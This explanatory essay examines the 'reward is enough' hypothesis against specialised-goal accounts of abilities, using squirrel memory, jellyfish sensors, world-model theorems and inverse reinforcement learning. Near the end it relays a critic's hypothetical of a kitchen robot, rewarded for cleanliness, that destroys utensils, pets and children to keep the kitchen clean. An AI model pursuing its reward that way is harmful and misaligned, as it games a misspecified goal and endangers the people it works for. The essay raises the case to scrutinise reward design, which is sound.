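# Reward maximisation and specialised goals as explanations of why intelligent abilities arise in animals and machines

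## What do the two explanations claim?

Grey squirrels bury nuts one at a time in autumn and dig them up weeks or months later, partly by remembering where they put them. Memory of this kind is an ability, a kind of competent behaviour that people name and study on its own. Researchers explain why animals and machines have such abilities in two main ways. The first treats each ability as the solution to its own goal. Memory solves the problem of storing a location and recalling it later, and a researcher explains it by stating that problem precisely and scoring attempts to solve it. The second treats all abilities as means to a single goal. Remembering where nuts are buried, recognising good nuts and fooling thieves all help a squirrel avoid hunger, so memory exists for the same reason as the other abilities. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), a paper by four researchers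 at the AI company DeepMind, puts forward this second explanation in a very general form, for both animals and machines.

Squirrels find the nuts they bury partly by memory, although biologists long assumed that they found them by smell. To test that assumption, Jacobs and Liman (1991), in *Grey squirrels remember the locations of buried nuts*, let eight hand-raised squirrels bury about ten hazelnuts each, one squirrel at a time, in an outdoor arena. The experimenters dug the nuts up and waited two, four or twelve days. Then they put fresh nuts in the squirrel's own sites and in an equal number of sites that other squirrels had chosen. A squirrel that relied on smell alone should have found both kinds equally easily. After two days, the squirrels retrieved on average 2.7 nuts from their own sites for each nut from another squirrel's site, although the area they searched held only 1.3 of their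 own for each of the others'. Smell also helps, since the squirrels always found at least one nut from another squirrel's site.

This result fits both explanations. The ratio is a score for recall, and a specialised goal supplies such a score. But the squirrels were also hungry, because the experimenters had withheld food for 24 hours, and some squirrels started burying nuts again after eating several.

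### Agent, environment and reward

Silver and colleagues take their vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies how to learn from reward. It divides the world in two. The agent is the part that decides, and the environment is everything else, including the agent's own body. For a squirrel, the agent is roughly the brain; the paws, the stomach, the oak tree and the rival squirrels all belong to the environment. At each moment the agent receives an observation and chooses an action in the light of everything it has observed and done so far. It also receives a reward, a single number that measures progress towards a goal. Its task is to make the total as large as possible:

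G = R₁ + R₂ + R₃ + … + Rₙ

Here R₁ is the reward at the first moment, Rₙ the reward at the last, and G the total. When chance affects the rewards, the agent maximises the average of G over the possible outcomes. Some versions of the formula give later rewards less weight, or use the average reward per moment when the interaction has no natural end.

The total reward matters because a useful action often brings no reward at the time. Squirrels bury nuts only after eating their fill (Jacobs and Liman had to hand out ten to fifteen shelled hazelnuts first), so if the reward is relief from hunger, burying a nut brings none immediately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the effort of burying a nut subtracts 1 point and eating it in January adds 5. A squirrel with four chances in five of finding the nut again gains 0.8 × 5 − 1 = 3 points on average. With one chance in ten, it loses half a point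 on average and would do better not to bury the nut. In the single-reward explanation, memory exists because of such differences in total reward.

### One goal per ability

The rival view is less a theory than a habit of research, and Silver and colleagues describe it through examples. Researchers have often framed social intelligence as a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each participant, from which nobody gains by switching alone. They have split language into several tasks:

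- parsing, or working out the grammatical structure of a sentence;
- part-of-speech tagging, or labelling each word as a noun, a verb and so on;
- lexical analysis, which deals with the text as separate words;
- sentiment analysis, or judging whether a text is favourable or hostile.

The usual goals for perception are segmentation, which divides an image into regions belonging to different objects, and recognition, which names the objects. Each goal has its own measure of success, and a program can do well on one but fail at another.

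The list was already getting shorter by 2021, because researchers had recast many perceptual tasks as learning from labelled examples and many language tasks as predicting text. These goals are broader, but each still covers only one ability. Lecture slides from McGill University based on the paper, also titled *Reward is Enough*, list both next-word prediction and parsing as goals for language. According to the slides, the specialised approach has made great progress in particular directions but has had great difficulty combining the pieces.

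### What the hypothesis states, and what it does not

The reward-is-enough hypothesis is that intelligence and its associated abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of ..." by an agent that acts in its environment. To subserve something is to be a means to it. The reward is one number at a time, not a list of several. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), a reply by critics, confirms this reading before disputing the hypothesis.

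The hypothesis does not depend on a particular reward. Silver and colleagues think that a squirrel maximising its survival time, number of offspring or freedom from pain would need much the same abilities as one minimising hunger. They also claim that an ability should arise even when nothing in the reward refers to it, because a rich enough environment makes it necessary. This excludes the easy case in which an engineer gets a program to label pictures by rewarding correct labels, which only rewrites the specialised goal as a reward.

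Sutton, one of the four authors, also proposed an older claim with a confusingly similar name, the reward hypothesis. It holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives. According to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), its original purpose was to organise thinking about goals. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) made it precise by treating a goal as a set of preferences among possible histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. They show that a reward depending only on the latest observation and action, with a suitable weighting of later rewards, can represent those preferences if and only if the preferences meet five conditions. One condition is completeness, which requires the goal to rank one of any two prospects above the other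 or rank them equal. The preferences of someone who finds justice and mercy incomparable do not meet this condition.

The reward hypothesis concerns which goals a reward can express, while reward-is-enough concerns which abilities an agent develops by pursuing a reward. A person could accept either and reject the other. Perhaps a single number can't express some human purposes, but a squirrel that minimises hunger might still need memory, planning and the ability to recognise nuts. Or perhaps a reward can express every goal, but agents that pursue rewards learn only narrow skills.

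Silver and colleagues cite the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". If goals are stated as rewards, then a general ability to maximise reward makes an agent intelligent "almost by definition", as Sutton put it to the psychologist Stephen Hanson in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021). *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) examines reward maximisation as one of six candidate definitions. Under such a definition, the hypothesis could more easily be wrong about particular abilities than about intelligence itself, since no definition guarantees that an agent good at earning reward will also have language or social skill.

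### An explanation and a conjecture

The phrase "reward is enough" covers two claims. One is explanatory: an observer can understand an agent's abilities by seeing how they help it get reward. This claim doesn't cover how the agent works inside or how it came to behave as it does. Hanson complained in the interview that the paper left out internal models, which an agent uses to predict the results of its actions. Sutton answered that they had no place in it: "Reward is enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution." The reward determines what an agent should compute and why, but researchers still have to find out how to compute it.

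The other claim is a conjecture about how to build intelligence. Silver and colleagues expect that powerful agents which learn from reward by trial and error, in complex environments, will in practice acquire the abilities associated with intelligence. If so, reinforcement learning is a complete route to artificial general intelligence, a machine that can flexibly achieve many different goals. They offer no guarantee about how much experience this would take. They grant that the speed of learning depends on the environment, the learning method and the assumptions built into the agent, and that learning can fail in artificially constructed environments. They also allow that an agent may learn from more than reward, for instance by learning to predict its own observations if that helps it to get more reward later.

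One of their own examples shows how the two claims differ. A newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn about lions. Running away serves the gazelle's reward, so the explanatory claim covers it, but the gazelle could not have learned it from reward. Conversely, if engineers built a machine that acquired a squirrel's memory from reward alone, they would know one way to produce such a memory, but not how squirrels came by theirs.

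### What the single reward is supposed to add

Silver and colleagues claim three advantages for their explanation over the specialised one. The most important for the argument is that it gives a reason for an ability's existence. A recall score measures how well a squirrel remembers and stops there, while hunger supplies a reason to remember anything at all. (Their own example is telling crocodiles from logs.)

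They also expect the single reward to cover aspects of an ability that are hard to write down as a goal. Their examples are calming an angry aggressor who may not be behaving rationally (social intelligence), discussing the best way to peel a fruit (language), and picking a sharp object out of a pocket by touch (perception). Some squirrels dig holes and put no nut in them, apparently to mislead onlookers, according to a researcher in Scientific American's *Do Squirrels Remember Where They Buried Their Nuts?*. A list of specialised goals would include this behaviour only if somebody had thought to add it, but a single reward for avoiding hunger would already cover it, because a squirrel that keeps more of its nuts is less hungry.

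The remaining advantage of reward maximisation is that it explains how abilities fit together. Delgado and Jacobs (2017), in *Caching for where and what*, point out that a hoarder has to retrieve as much as it can while losing as little as it can to thieves. A squirrel could remember where its nuts were most easily if it put them all in one hole, but a thief who found that hole could take every nut. Separate goals for memory and security do not settle how much of one to give up for the other. Hunger does, because the squirrel loses the same amount of food whether a nut is forgotten or stolen.

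Silver and colleagues illustrate this point with the board game Go. Earlier programs handled openings by memorising sequences, shapes by pattern recognition, tactics by local search and endgames by combinatorial game theory, a branch of mathematics. These parts were very hard to combine. DeepMind's program AlphaZero received a reward of 0 until the end of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Its skills developed together, so they did not need to be combined afterwards.

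### Three processes under one name

"Maximising reward" can refer to natural selection, to learning within one lifetime, or to the training of a machine. Silver and colleagues apply the phrase to all three.

Natural selection tends to increase fitness, or reproductive success, over generations. Silver and colleagues count fitness as one possible reward. It is an unusual one because no squirrel receives it as a signal from moment to moment; squirrels that found their nuts left more young. Biologists usually explain hoarding by natural selection. *Individual variation in spatial reference memory influences cache site choice* reports the view that adaptation has specialised the spatial memory of food-storing species for hoarding. Delgado and Jacobs likewise reason that the demands of hoarding "should select for mnemonics", or memory aids. They gave 45 wild fox squirrels a series of 16 nuts of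 four species, and found that the squirrels buried each species in its own area when all the nuts came from one spot. Such grouping could make the sites easier to remember.

Lifetime learning changes one individual's behaviour through its own experience. The reward is internal, such as relief from hunger, and need not match fitness. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues connect the two by proposing that evolution favours whichever internal rewards lead to reproductive success. Silver and colleagues similarly suggest that fitness may explain the brain a human baby is born with, and that learning from an internal reward may explain how that brain acquires an adult's abilities.

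When engineers train a machine, they choose the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program to earn more of it. The reward may not match what the engineers want, so Bowling and colleagues treat the agent's preferences and its designer's preferences as separate cases.

Whether an ability exists because of reward can depend on whether one means natural selection or learning within a lifetime. Selection could have given squirrels their memory even if no living squirrel ever improved its recall by finding a nut. Learning within a lifetime would require earlier successful searches. Jacobs and Liman's experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because its squirrels had already had practice. Although they had grown up in human care, they were between seven months and two years old and often hoarded nuts and hamster chow in their cages.

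In the AIhub interview, Sutton cites both AlphaZero and evolution as examples of simple goals producing enormous complexity. AlphaZero is evidence of what a learner can acquire from a reward that people defined. But evolution took place across populations, and most of what it produced, including a gazelle's readiness to run, is in place before the individual learns anything.

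## When does earning reward require an ability?

The case for the reward-is-enough hypothesis rests mainly on an argument about what a complex environment requires. Silver and colleagues make it informally, but it has three steps:

1. The natural world is complex.
2. In a world that complex, behaviour without abilities such as perception, memory and social skill cannot earn as much reward as the best behaviour that has them.
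3. Therefore, any behaviour that earns the most reward possible exhibits those abilities.

An environment demands an ability when no behaviour without it earns as much reward as the best behaviour with it. If an environment demands memory, then by definition the most rewarding behaviour there includes memory. The claim that complex environments demand the abilities people associate with intelligence is open to doubt. Silver and colleagues support it mostly with examples, such as recognising faces to tell friends from enemies, or understanding a shouted warning to duck. Some of their wording is cautious. They write that an agent that can anticipate and influence others can "typically" earn more reward, and that maximising reward will produce social intelligence if the environment demands it.

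"Reward is enough" gives a more general argument for learning. An early human might have been born in the Arctic or in Africa, faced polar bears or lions, and built with ice or mud. The same person might later have taken up hunting or farming, or gone blind. The detailed knowledge needed for all these possible lives would not fit into one brain at birth. An agent that does as well as possible in whichever life it gets must therefore learn much of what it knows during that life.

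### The best behaviour and the behaviour an agent learns

The argument is about the behaviour that earns the most reward, but an agent that tries to earn more may never find that behaviour. In the earlier example with invented numbers, burying a nut gains 3 points on average for a squirrel with a good memory and loses half a point for one with a poor memory. A squirrel that starts with neither habit loses points if it only buries nuts, so it learns to stop, and it gains nothing if it only memorises places, because it has no nuts to find there. Trial and error can therefore leave it with neither habit, although the most rewarding behaviour combines both. Only the separate conjecture of Silver and colleagues about powerful learners addresses this problem, and it does not guarantee that learning will be quick.

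"The most reward possible" also depends on the agent. Silver and colleagues assume an agent that has limited machinery, such as a fixed number of neurons, and must act in real time. For example, a lion may attack while the agent is still deciding whether to run. An ability that takes too long or needs too large a brain will not be part of that agent's best available behaviour, even if it would be useful to another agent.

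### Ten nuts or ninety

The demand for an ability can change while the reward stays the same. Suppose that a wood has 100 possible hiding places, that 10 of them hold a nut, and that a hungry squirrel wants one nut as soon as possible. If it remembers where the nuts are, it needs one search. If it doesn't, it digs in random order, never twice in the same place, and the average number of searches up to the first nut is

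(places + 1) / (nuts + 1) = 101 / 11 ≈ 9.2

The formula comes from counting the empty holes. In the order the squirrel digs, the 10 nuts split the 90 empty places into 11 runs: one before the first nut, nine between nuts and one after the last. All 11 runs have the same average length, 90/11 or about 8.2, so the squirrel digs about 8.2 empty holes on average before it finds a nut.

With 90 nuts in the same 100 places, the average falls to 101/91, or about 1.1. The gap is just as striking if the squirrel needs ten nuts:

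| Average number of searches | 10 nuts in 100 places | 90 nuts in 100 places |
|---|---|---|
| One nut, with memory | 1 | 1 |
| One nut, without memory | 9.2 | 1.1 |
| Ten nuts, with memory | 10 | 10 |
| Ten nuts, without memory | 91.8 | 11.1 |

Strictly, maximising reward requires memory in both woods, because 1.1 searches is more than 1. But brains use energy. If remembering a nut took half as much energy as a search, memory would still save the energy of 7.7 searches on the first nut in the sparse wood. In the rich wood it would waste the energy of about 0.4 searches, so the best behaviour there would not use memory. Both squirrels are trying to avoid hunger, so hunger alone cannot explain why one should remember and the other should not. The calculation also suggests that animals living on a few scattered stores should have better memories, a pattern that biologists have looked for in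 food-storing birds.

A better sense of smell would also change the result. Squirrels find some nuts by smell, and one that could smell every buried nut from a distance would need only one search in either wood, with no memory. A squirrel in the sparse wood needs some way of locating nuts, and memory is one of several. This is a general difficulty for the claim that complexity requires particular abilities, because a problem often has more than one solution, and the solution need not involve intelligence. Turner, Morgan and Griffiths, in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, give the example of poison, which protects an animal from predators that it never detects. However, the animal has to make the poison even when no predator is nearby.

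### Would almost any reward do?

Silver and colleagues suggest that the choice of reward might matter little in a rich enough world, because maximising even a trivial reward would require a large share of human abilities. They imagine an agent that receives +1 each time it collects a round pebble. It needs to recognise round pebbles and pick them up. To collect more, it may need to find its way to pebble beaches and understand how waves and tides move the stones. To collect as many as possible, it may have to quarry rock and shape new pebbles, persuade people to help, invent machinery or build a corporation.

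This is a thought experiment, and the list of abilities is a guess about what an excellent pebble collector would do. A story of this kind could link nearly any ability to pebbles, which raises the separate question of whether any observation could count against the hypothesis. The example also depends on the reward having no upper limit and on the world containing quarries and people who might help. An agent rewarded only for its first pebble can stop after one, and an agent confined to a small beach with fifty pebbles does not need a corporation. If the reward is the same whatever the agent does, all behaviours earn the same total, so earning it requires no particular ability.

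"Almost any reward" therefore has to mean almost any reward that cleverer behaviour can increase. Hunger only partly meets this condition, because a full squirrel gains nothing from eating another nut today but can still improve its chances of eating in January.

### Does the environment do the explaining?

In the nut calculation, the value of memory changes with the environment even though the reward stays fixed. In the pebble example, an odd reward leads to familiar abilities because the environment is familiar. Both examples suggest that the environment explains much of why earning reward requires a particular ability.

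The philosopher Godfrey-Smith defended a view of this kind 25 years before *Reward is enough*. *Naturalism and teleology* (Godfrey-Smith, 1996) proposed the environmental complexity thesis, that cognition is for coping with a complex environment. The thesis does not mention reward. Godfrey-Smith defended it as an externalist explanation, which explains an organism's features by features of its surroundings.

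Silver and colleagues accept that a person's friends, teachers and tools shape that person's abilities, and they trace echolocation in bats and tool use in chimpanzees to different rewards in different environments. But they ask which general goal could give rise to every kind of intelligence, and set aside the question of which environment produces the most. That choice is reasonable, but it means that the reward explains what all the cases have in common, and something else must explain why one squirrel needs memory and another doesn't.

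Godfrey-Smith later gave up the externalist part of the thesis, explaining in an interview with Richard Marshall that the complexity an organism faces often depends on its own traits and earlier actions, so the organism and its environment influence each other. Godfrey-Smith repeated the correction in 2017, still seeing value in the thesis but calling it a mistake to have made it externalist. The squirrel, for example, has to search 100 places because it buried its nuts one by one, and an animal in the same wood that never stored food would not have this problem.

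Whether an ability is needed also depends on how much the reward makes the results of each behaviour matter. The environment determines only what those results are. If finding a nut sooner brought no benefit, taking 9.2 searches would be no worse than taking one.

Turner and colleagues combine the two in a mathematical model of a jellyfish that can either flee or stay where it is. One type of jellyfish has no sensor and always flees. Another has a touch sensor and flees only when it feels a strong enough signal. The sensor is worth having if

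benefit of rightly staying put > losses from missed predators + cost of the sensor

Sensors can use a lot of energy; a blowfly's retina uses 8% of the animal's total. In the model, complexity is the expected loss from fleeing when there is no predator, divided by the expected loss from missing a predator. A value near 1 means that both mistakes matter about equally, and a value near 0 means that only missing a predator matters much. Complexity therefore depends on payoffs as well as on how common predators are.

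In one of their cases, predators are present a quarter of the time, fleeing from nothing reduces fitness by 10 units, and missing a predator reduces it by 35. Complexity is then (10 × 0.75) / (35 × 0.25), or 0.86. If the predators become deadlier, so that missing one reduces fitness by 70, complexity falls to 0.43. Whether a jellyfish still benefits from its sensor then depends on how accurate the sensor is. A jellyfish that judges correctly 69% of the time, whether or not a predator is there, gains 5.2 units over always fleeing by staying put when it is safe. It loses 2.7 units to missed predators before the change and 5.4 after, so after the change it would do better to ignore its sensor and always flee. A jellyfish that is right 93% of the time still benefits after the change, because it gains 7.0 units, loses only 1.2 to missed predators, and uses less than half a unit on its sensor.

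Turner and colleagues conclude that the same change can lead one population of jellyfish to evolve better sensors and another to lose them, depending on how good the sensors already were. Yet the fittest possible jellyfish after the change would still have a good sensor, so natural selection, like a learner, can miss the best behaviour. The two populations differ because of their histories, not their environment or payoffs.

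### A theorem about world models

A world model is information inside an agent that can be used to predict the effects of its actions. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent good enough at a wide enough range of goals must have one, whatever its design and however it learned.

The theorem concerns a simplified world with a finite number of states, in which the agent always sees which state it is in. The agent has at least two actions. An action taken in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability P, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The world model consists of estimates of these probabilities.

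There is no reward in this setting. The agent receives a goal and acts on it. A simple goal is to reach a certain state, either at once or eventually, and goals can form sequences or alternatives. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine through a fixed series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. Two numbers describe the agent's competence:

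- The goal depth n is the largest number of steps in a sequence that the agent can handle.
- The failure rate δ (delta) limits how far the agent may fall short of the best possible performance. With δ = 0.1, it must succeed at least 90% as often as the best possible agent, on every goal up to depth n. If the best agent would succeed 80% of the time, this one must succeed at least 72% of the time.

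From the choices of such an agent, an observer can work out an estimate P̂ of each probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.25 at depth 10 and 0.07 at depth 100. Depth can make up for unreliability, since an agent with δ = 0.5 still gives an error of at most 0.10 at depth 100. For a rare event with P = 0.01, however, the limit on the error at depth 100 and δ = 0.1 is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself, so even a very capable agent may know nothing of some unlikely outcomes.

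The proof gives the agent either-or goals. Suppose that shaking a certain branch brings down a nut with probability P, and an observer wants to find P by watching a squirrel. The squirrel must turn left or right before shaking the branch 20 times. If it turns left, it succeeds when at most k shakes bring down a nut, and if it turns right, it succeeds when more than k do. A competent squirrel turns in the direction more likely to bring success. The observer raises k from 0 one step at a time and notes where the squirrel switches from right to left. If P is 0.35, a perfect squirrel switches when k reaches 7, so the observer estimates P as 7/20, or 0.35.

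The observer needs to see only the squirrel's first turn for each value of k, not the inside of its brain. The observer can work out the probability from these choices, so whatever produces them must contain that probability. A higher failure rate makes the estimate worse because a less reliable squirrel may switch slightly too early or too late, when the two outcomes are almost equally likely. More shakes make the estimate better, for the same reason that 100 tosses of a coin reveal more about its bias than ten.

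Richens and colleagues prove that an agent needs no such knowledge if it must reach each goal with its next action. A world model becomes necessary only when goals take several steps. To choose between two branches for a single shake, a squirrel has to know which one is likelier to drop a nut, but not how likely. If the branches are equally likely to drop one, either choice is best, whatever that probability is.

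The researchers also tested a simpler version of the procedure on agents in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents had learned about this world from records of 500 to 10,000 random steps. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.157 for agents with the least experience to 0.034 for those with the most. Every agent failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the procedure still worked. This is encouraging because real agents also do better on some goals than others. However, the researchers had built these agents to learn a model and plan with it, so the result is not evidence that agents without a built-in model acquire one.

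### Agents that cannot see everything

Animals do not see the whole state of the world, and they may act partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases. For agents that choose at random, the failure rate has to be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between left and right always succeeds at least half as often as the best agent, yet nothing can be learned from its choices.

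Surprisingly, the result for limited sight holds even if all the states look the same to the agent. This is because the either-or goals have no time limit. An agent that wanders at random will eventually come back to the branch and shake it again, so it doesn't need to know how to find its way. It only has to make the right choice at the start, which requires knowing the odds. Cifuentes points out that the result might not hold if slowness were penalised.

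A more serious problem is that the goals refer to the true state of the world, so an agent can achieve one without noticing. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, and every state looked the same, the best behaviour would not depend on the probabilities and the agent would need no world model. This matters for the reward-is-enough hypothesis because Silver and colleagues define reward as a special kind of observation. An agent that maximises reward has no reason to know about parts of the world that never affect its observations or its reward.

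Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. Each offers a choice between only two sequences, such as bringing down a nut on all of r shakes or on none of s shakes. This makes the theorem easier to apply to real agents, which are unlikely to have mastered every complicated goal.

### From one reward to many goals

The theorem applies to agents that are good at many goals, but a reward-maximising agent has only one. An agent can achieve a single goal without knowing most of the world. If one safe tree always holds more nuts than a squirrel can eat, the squirrel does best to go there whatever the odds on every other branch, so an observer can't infer those odds from its choices. Richens and colleagues note that an observer must know the best behaviour for several goals to recover all the probabilities.

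The theorem therefore supports the hypothesis only if a single reward in a rich world forces an agent to become good at many subgoals. Silver and colleagues argue that it does, because an animal's life is so varied that avoiding hunger or reproducing may require "a vast variety of subgoals", such as foraging, fighting and fleeing. This is plausible, but it is another claim about what environments require, and they again support it with examples.

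Even a varied life may not produce the competence the theorem requires. How much a subgoal affects total reward depends on how often it comes up and how much is at stake. A squirrel that copes badly with something that happens once in ten years loses very little reward, but it fails the theorem's condition, which covers every goal in the set. A squirrel also doesn't need to bet on how many of 20 shakes will bring down a nut in order to feed itself. Richens and colleagues expect that other sets of tasks would also be enough for a proof, and their experiment suggests that good average performance may be enough. A proof that starts from one reward in one environment would have to show that the reward leads to such a set.

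Richens and colleagues describe a situation in nature that might come close, in which an animal has to succeed at the first attempt because failure could kill it. Such an animal cannot work out each new task by trial and error, so if it is good at many tasks of several steps, it must already have a world model. They suggest that abilities such as imagination and reasoning about other minds could have grown out of such models, and that theories tracing these abilities to uncertain food supplies or complex social life might then be unnecessary. The theorem does not establish this, because it proves only that the information is present in the animal's choices, and an animal could have that information without using it to plan or imagine anything.

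## Can any behaviour be explained as maximising some reward?

The argument about demand starts from a reward and works out which abilities an agent needs to earn it. A researcher who instead chooses the reward after watching the behaviour can explain any behaviour as reward maximisation. Suppose a squirrel buries nuts, never goes back for them and starves. The researcher could set the reward to 1 at each moment when a squirrel does exactly what this one did, and 0 otherwise. Over n moments this squirrel earns n, the most possible, so it has maximised its reward. The same method works for a squirrel that runs in circles. A reward that is always 0 is even simpler, and every behaviour maximises it.

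If saying that a squirrel "maximises reward" means only that we can find some reward its behaviour maximises, the claim is true of every imaginable squirrel. It therefore gives no reason to expect squirrels to remember where they put their nuts rather than forget.

### Working backwards from behaviour to reward

Computer scientists met this problem when they tried to infer rewards from behaviour, a task known as inverse reinforcement learning. Ng and Russell set out the task in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). They wanted to use it to teach a machine a skill by showing it an expert, and to find out which reward a natural system is maximising. They worked out which rewards make a given behaviour the best possible. There are many, and they always include the reward that is zero everywhere, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* calls a "silly" solution.

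Even sensible rewards are hard to tell apart. The earlier squirrel loses 1 point by burying a nut and has an 80% chance of finding it again. Suppose an observer knows this but not E, the value of eating the nut. Burying is worthwhile whenever 0.8 × E is more than 1, so an observer who sees the squirrel bury nuts learns only that E is above 1.25, which could mean 1.3 or 5,000. Watching the same squirrel in the same wood for longer does not help. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, credit Russell with observing in 1998 that even perfect information about the best behaviour is not enough to determine the reward.

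Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that makes the observed behaviour better than its alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out the zero reward and gives a definite answer, but an animal's actual reward need not be the one with the widest margin. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the ambiguity is harmless if someone only wants to compute the best behaviour, since they can use any reward that has the same best behaviours as the true one. That is not enough to explain the squirrel's behaviour, because two rewards with the same best behaviours in one wood may have different best behaviours in another.

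That disagreement also makes progress possible. If the squirrel still buries nuts when thieves cut its chance of recovering one to 0.4, E must be above 2.5. If it stops when the chance falls to 0.1, E must be below 10. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which Singh co-wrote five years before *Reward is enough*, develops this idea into a general method. An experimenter who can put the agent in any environment can find its reward to any chosen accuracy. This takes surprisingly few environments, and multiplying the number of states by a thousand adds only a fixed number more. One ambiguity always remains but hardly matters, because doubling every reward and every cost changes no behaviour in any environment.

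The method assumes that the agent has the same reward in every environment and does as well as it can in each. Under that assumption, the agent's behaviour in a second environment can rule out a reward designed to fit its behaviour in the first. For example, a squirrel rewarded for repeating its exact movements from one wood would repeat them in another, even if the nuts were elsewhere. If the squirrel changes its movements to find the nuts, it did not have that reward. Somebody could write a new reward that fits its behaviour in both woods, but only after watching it in both.

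### Rewards that nobody chose for the purpose

Silver and colleagues concede that a suitably chosen reward can produce any behaviour, citing the economist Debreu's 1954 work on representing preferences by numbers. They intend their own hypothesis to be "much stronger", because it concerns simple rewards defined without reference to the abilities they produce.

This reply escapes the simplest version of the charge. A reward designed to fit a behaviour has to be as detailed as that behaviour and needs more detail for each ability added, whereas hunger stays the same whichever ability a researcher uses it to explain. A researcher who chooses hunger because it explains memory can't then choose a different reward to explain fooling thieves.

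A defender of the hypothesis can still explain why a squirrel lacks some ability by saying that its wood does not require the ability, that its brain is too small, or that it has not had time to learn. Silver and colleagues allow for all three explanations. Any of them may be true, but each needs evidence beyond the missing ability itself. The calculation with ten and ninety nuts provides such evidence about the environment, because it gives the value of memory before anyone has tested a squirrel. Without a calculation or measurement like this, a researcher infers that the environment requires an ability because the animal has it, and then uses that requirement to explain the ability.

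"Simple" is also imprecise. A reward of 1 for remembering a nut takes no more words to describe than a reward of 1 for eating one. Hunger is the better explanation because it can be described without referring to memory, and because biologists have other reasons to think squirrels get hungry.

### Two critics

The data scientist Herbert Roitblat argues in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* that the reward explanation is circular. Silver and colleagues describe intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure success by reward, and then explain intelligence by the maximisation of reward. Roitblat compares them to the candidate in a Molière play who says opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. The comparison is fair for intelligence as a whole, but less so for memory, because biologists can establish that squirrels get hungry, that thieves take nuts and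 that the nuts lie far apart without testing a squirrel's memory.

Roitblat also objects that the evidence is selective, and cites a precedent. The psychologist B. F. Skinner explained speech by past rewards. In 1959 the linguist Noam Chomsky objected that a person who looks at a painting and says "Dutch" could just as well have said "crooked" or "hideous". For each remark, Skinner had to assume that some feature of the painting had once led to a reward for saying it, but he could not say which feature. Many of the examples in *Reward is enough* have a similar weakness. They start with an ability that people or animals are known to have and describe a situation in which it would be rewarded, and such a situation can almost always be found.

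Roitblat also criticises hidden assumptions. AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules, a way of searching ahead, and a format that takes a board position as input and gives a probability for each move as output. It therefore did not have to discover that it was playing a game, that players take turns, or that throwing the board on the floor is not a move. Roitblat argues that rewards can only select among actions that are already available, so a mouse thrown into a cave does not learn to fly and use sonar.

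This weakens AlphaZero as evidence that reward is enough to build intelligence. It weakens the explanatory claim much less, because Silver and colleagues accept that agents have limited machinery and inborn knowledge, like the gazelle that runs from its first lion. A reader replying under the article defended them similarly, arguing that survival and reproduction had shaped the learning machinery itself. Roitblat's contrast between selecting and creating is also too sharp. AlphaZero's designers supplied every legal move, but AlphaZero combined those moves into new opening sequences.

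Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, criticises a different example, a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness. Silver and colleagues expect such a robot to need social intelligence so that it can encourage young children to make less mess. Glukhov replies that the robot could keep the kitchen clean for ever by destroying the utensils, the pets and the children. To prevent this, its designers must add prohibitions and revise them when the family gets a new pet. With each addition, the reward looks more like a list of the behaviour the designers want. However, the robot would need a good deal of perception and planning to defeat a household. The example is therefore a stronger objection to the prediction that the robot would learn gentle persuasion than to the prediction that it would become intelligent.

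Glukhov's examples from economics are harder to explain. Innovators typically gain little or nothing from their innovations, because most of the benefit goes to the rest of society, and a typical criminal would earn more over a lifetime by other means. Maximising income therefore explains neither group's behaviour. An economist can add a sense of calling to the innovator's reward, but Glukhov objects that no one can then identify what the innovator is maximising. Silver and colleagues never claim that people maximise income, so these cases do not refute them. But anyone who applies their hypothesis to people has to commit to a particular reward and risk being wrong, because a reward adjusted to fit each person explains nothing.

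Glukhov also objects that inventing literature and art may bring people no reward and can leave them much worse off. He argues that explaining each by a benefit of its own, such as holding a community together, amounts to giving each a specialised goal. Another possibility is that people needed language for warnings and bargaining, and the ability to tell stories came with it without bringing any benefit of its own.

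### Abilities that come with other abilities

A trait of that kind is a by-product. It exists because it comes with something useful, not because it was selected or rewarded for its own sake. TechTalks recounts the best-known illustration, which the biologists Gould and Lewontin gave in 1979. Spandrels are the roughly triangular spaces where neighbouring arches meet. A design with four arches produces them whether or not anyone wants them, but those in St Mark's in Venice are so lavishly decorated that a visitor might think the architect built the arches to make room for the pictures. Gould and Lewontin accused their colleagues of assuming too readily that every trait must have a benefit of its own.

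One theory held that the Aztecs sacrificed people because they were short of meat. But other protein was easy to get, only privileged people ate the victims, and they ate only certain parts. A society that killed for food would have wasted less and shared the meat more widely. The theory failed because the Aztecs did not behave as they would have if meat had been the reward.

The definition of demand can also fail to exclude by-products. Suppose a squirrel cannot remember its nuts without also remembering every bench in the park. Then no squirrel that forgets the benches can eat as well as one that remembers them, so the definition counts a memory for benches as demanded by the park, even though that memory does nothing to help the squirrel eat. An ability is a by-product if the squirrel would eat just as well after losing it and keeping all its other abilities, even if no real squirrel could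 lose it alone.

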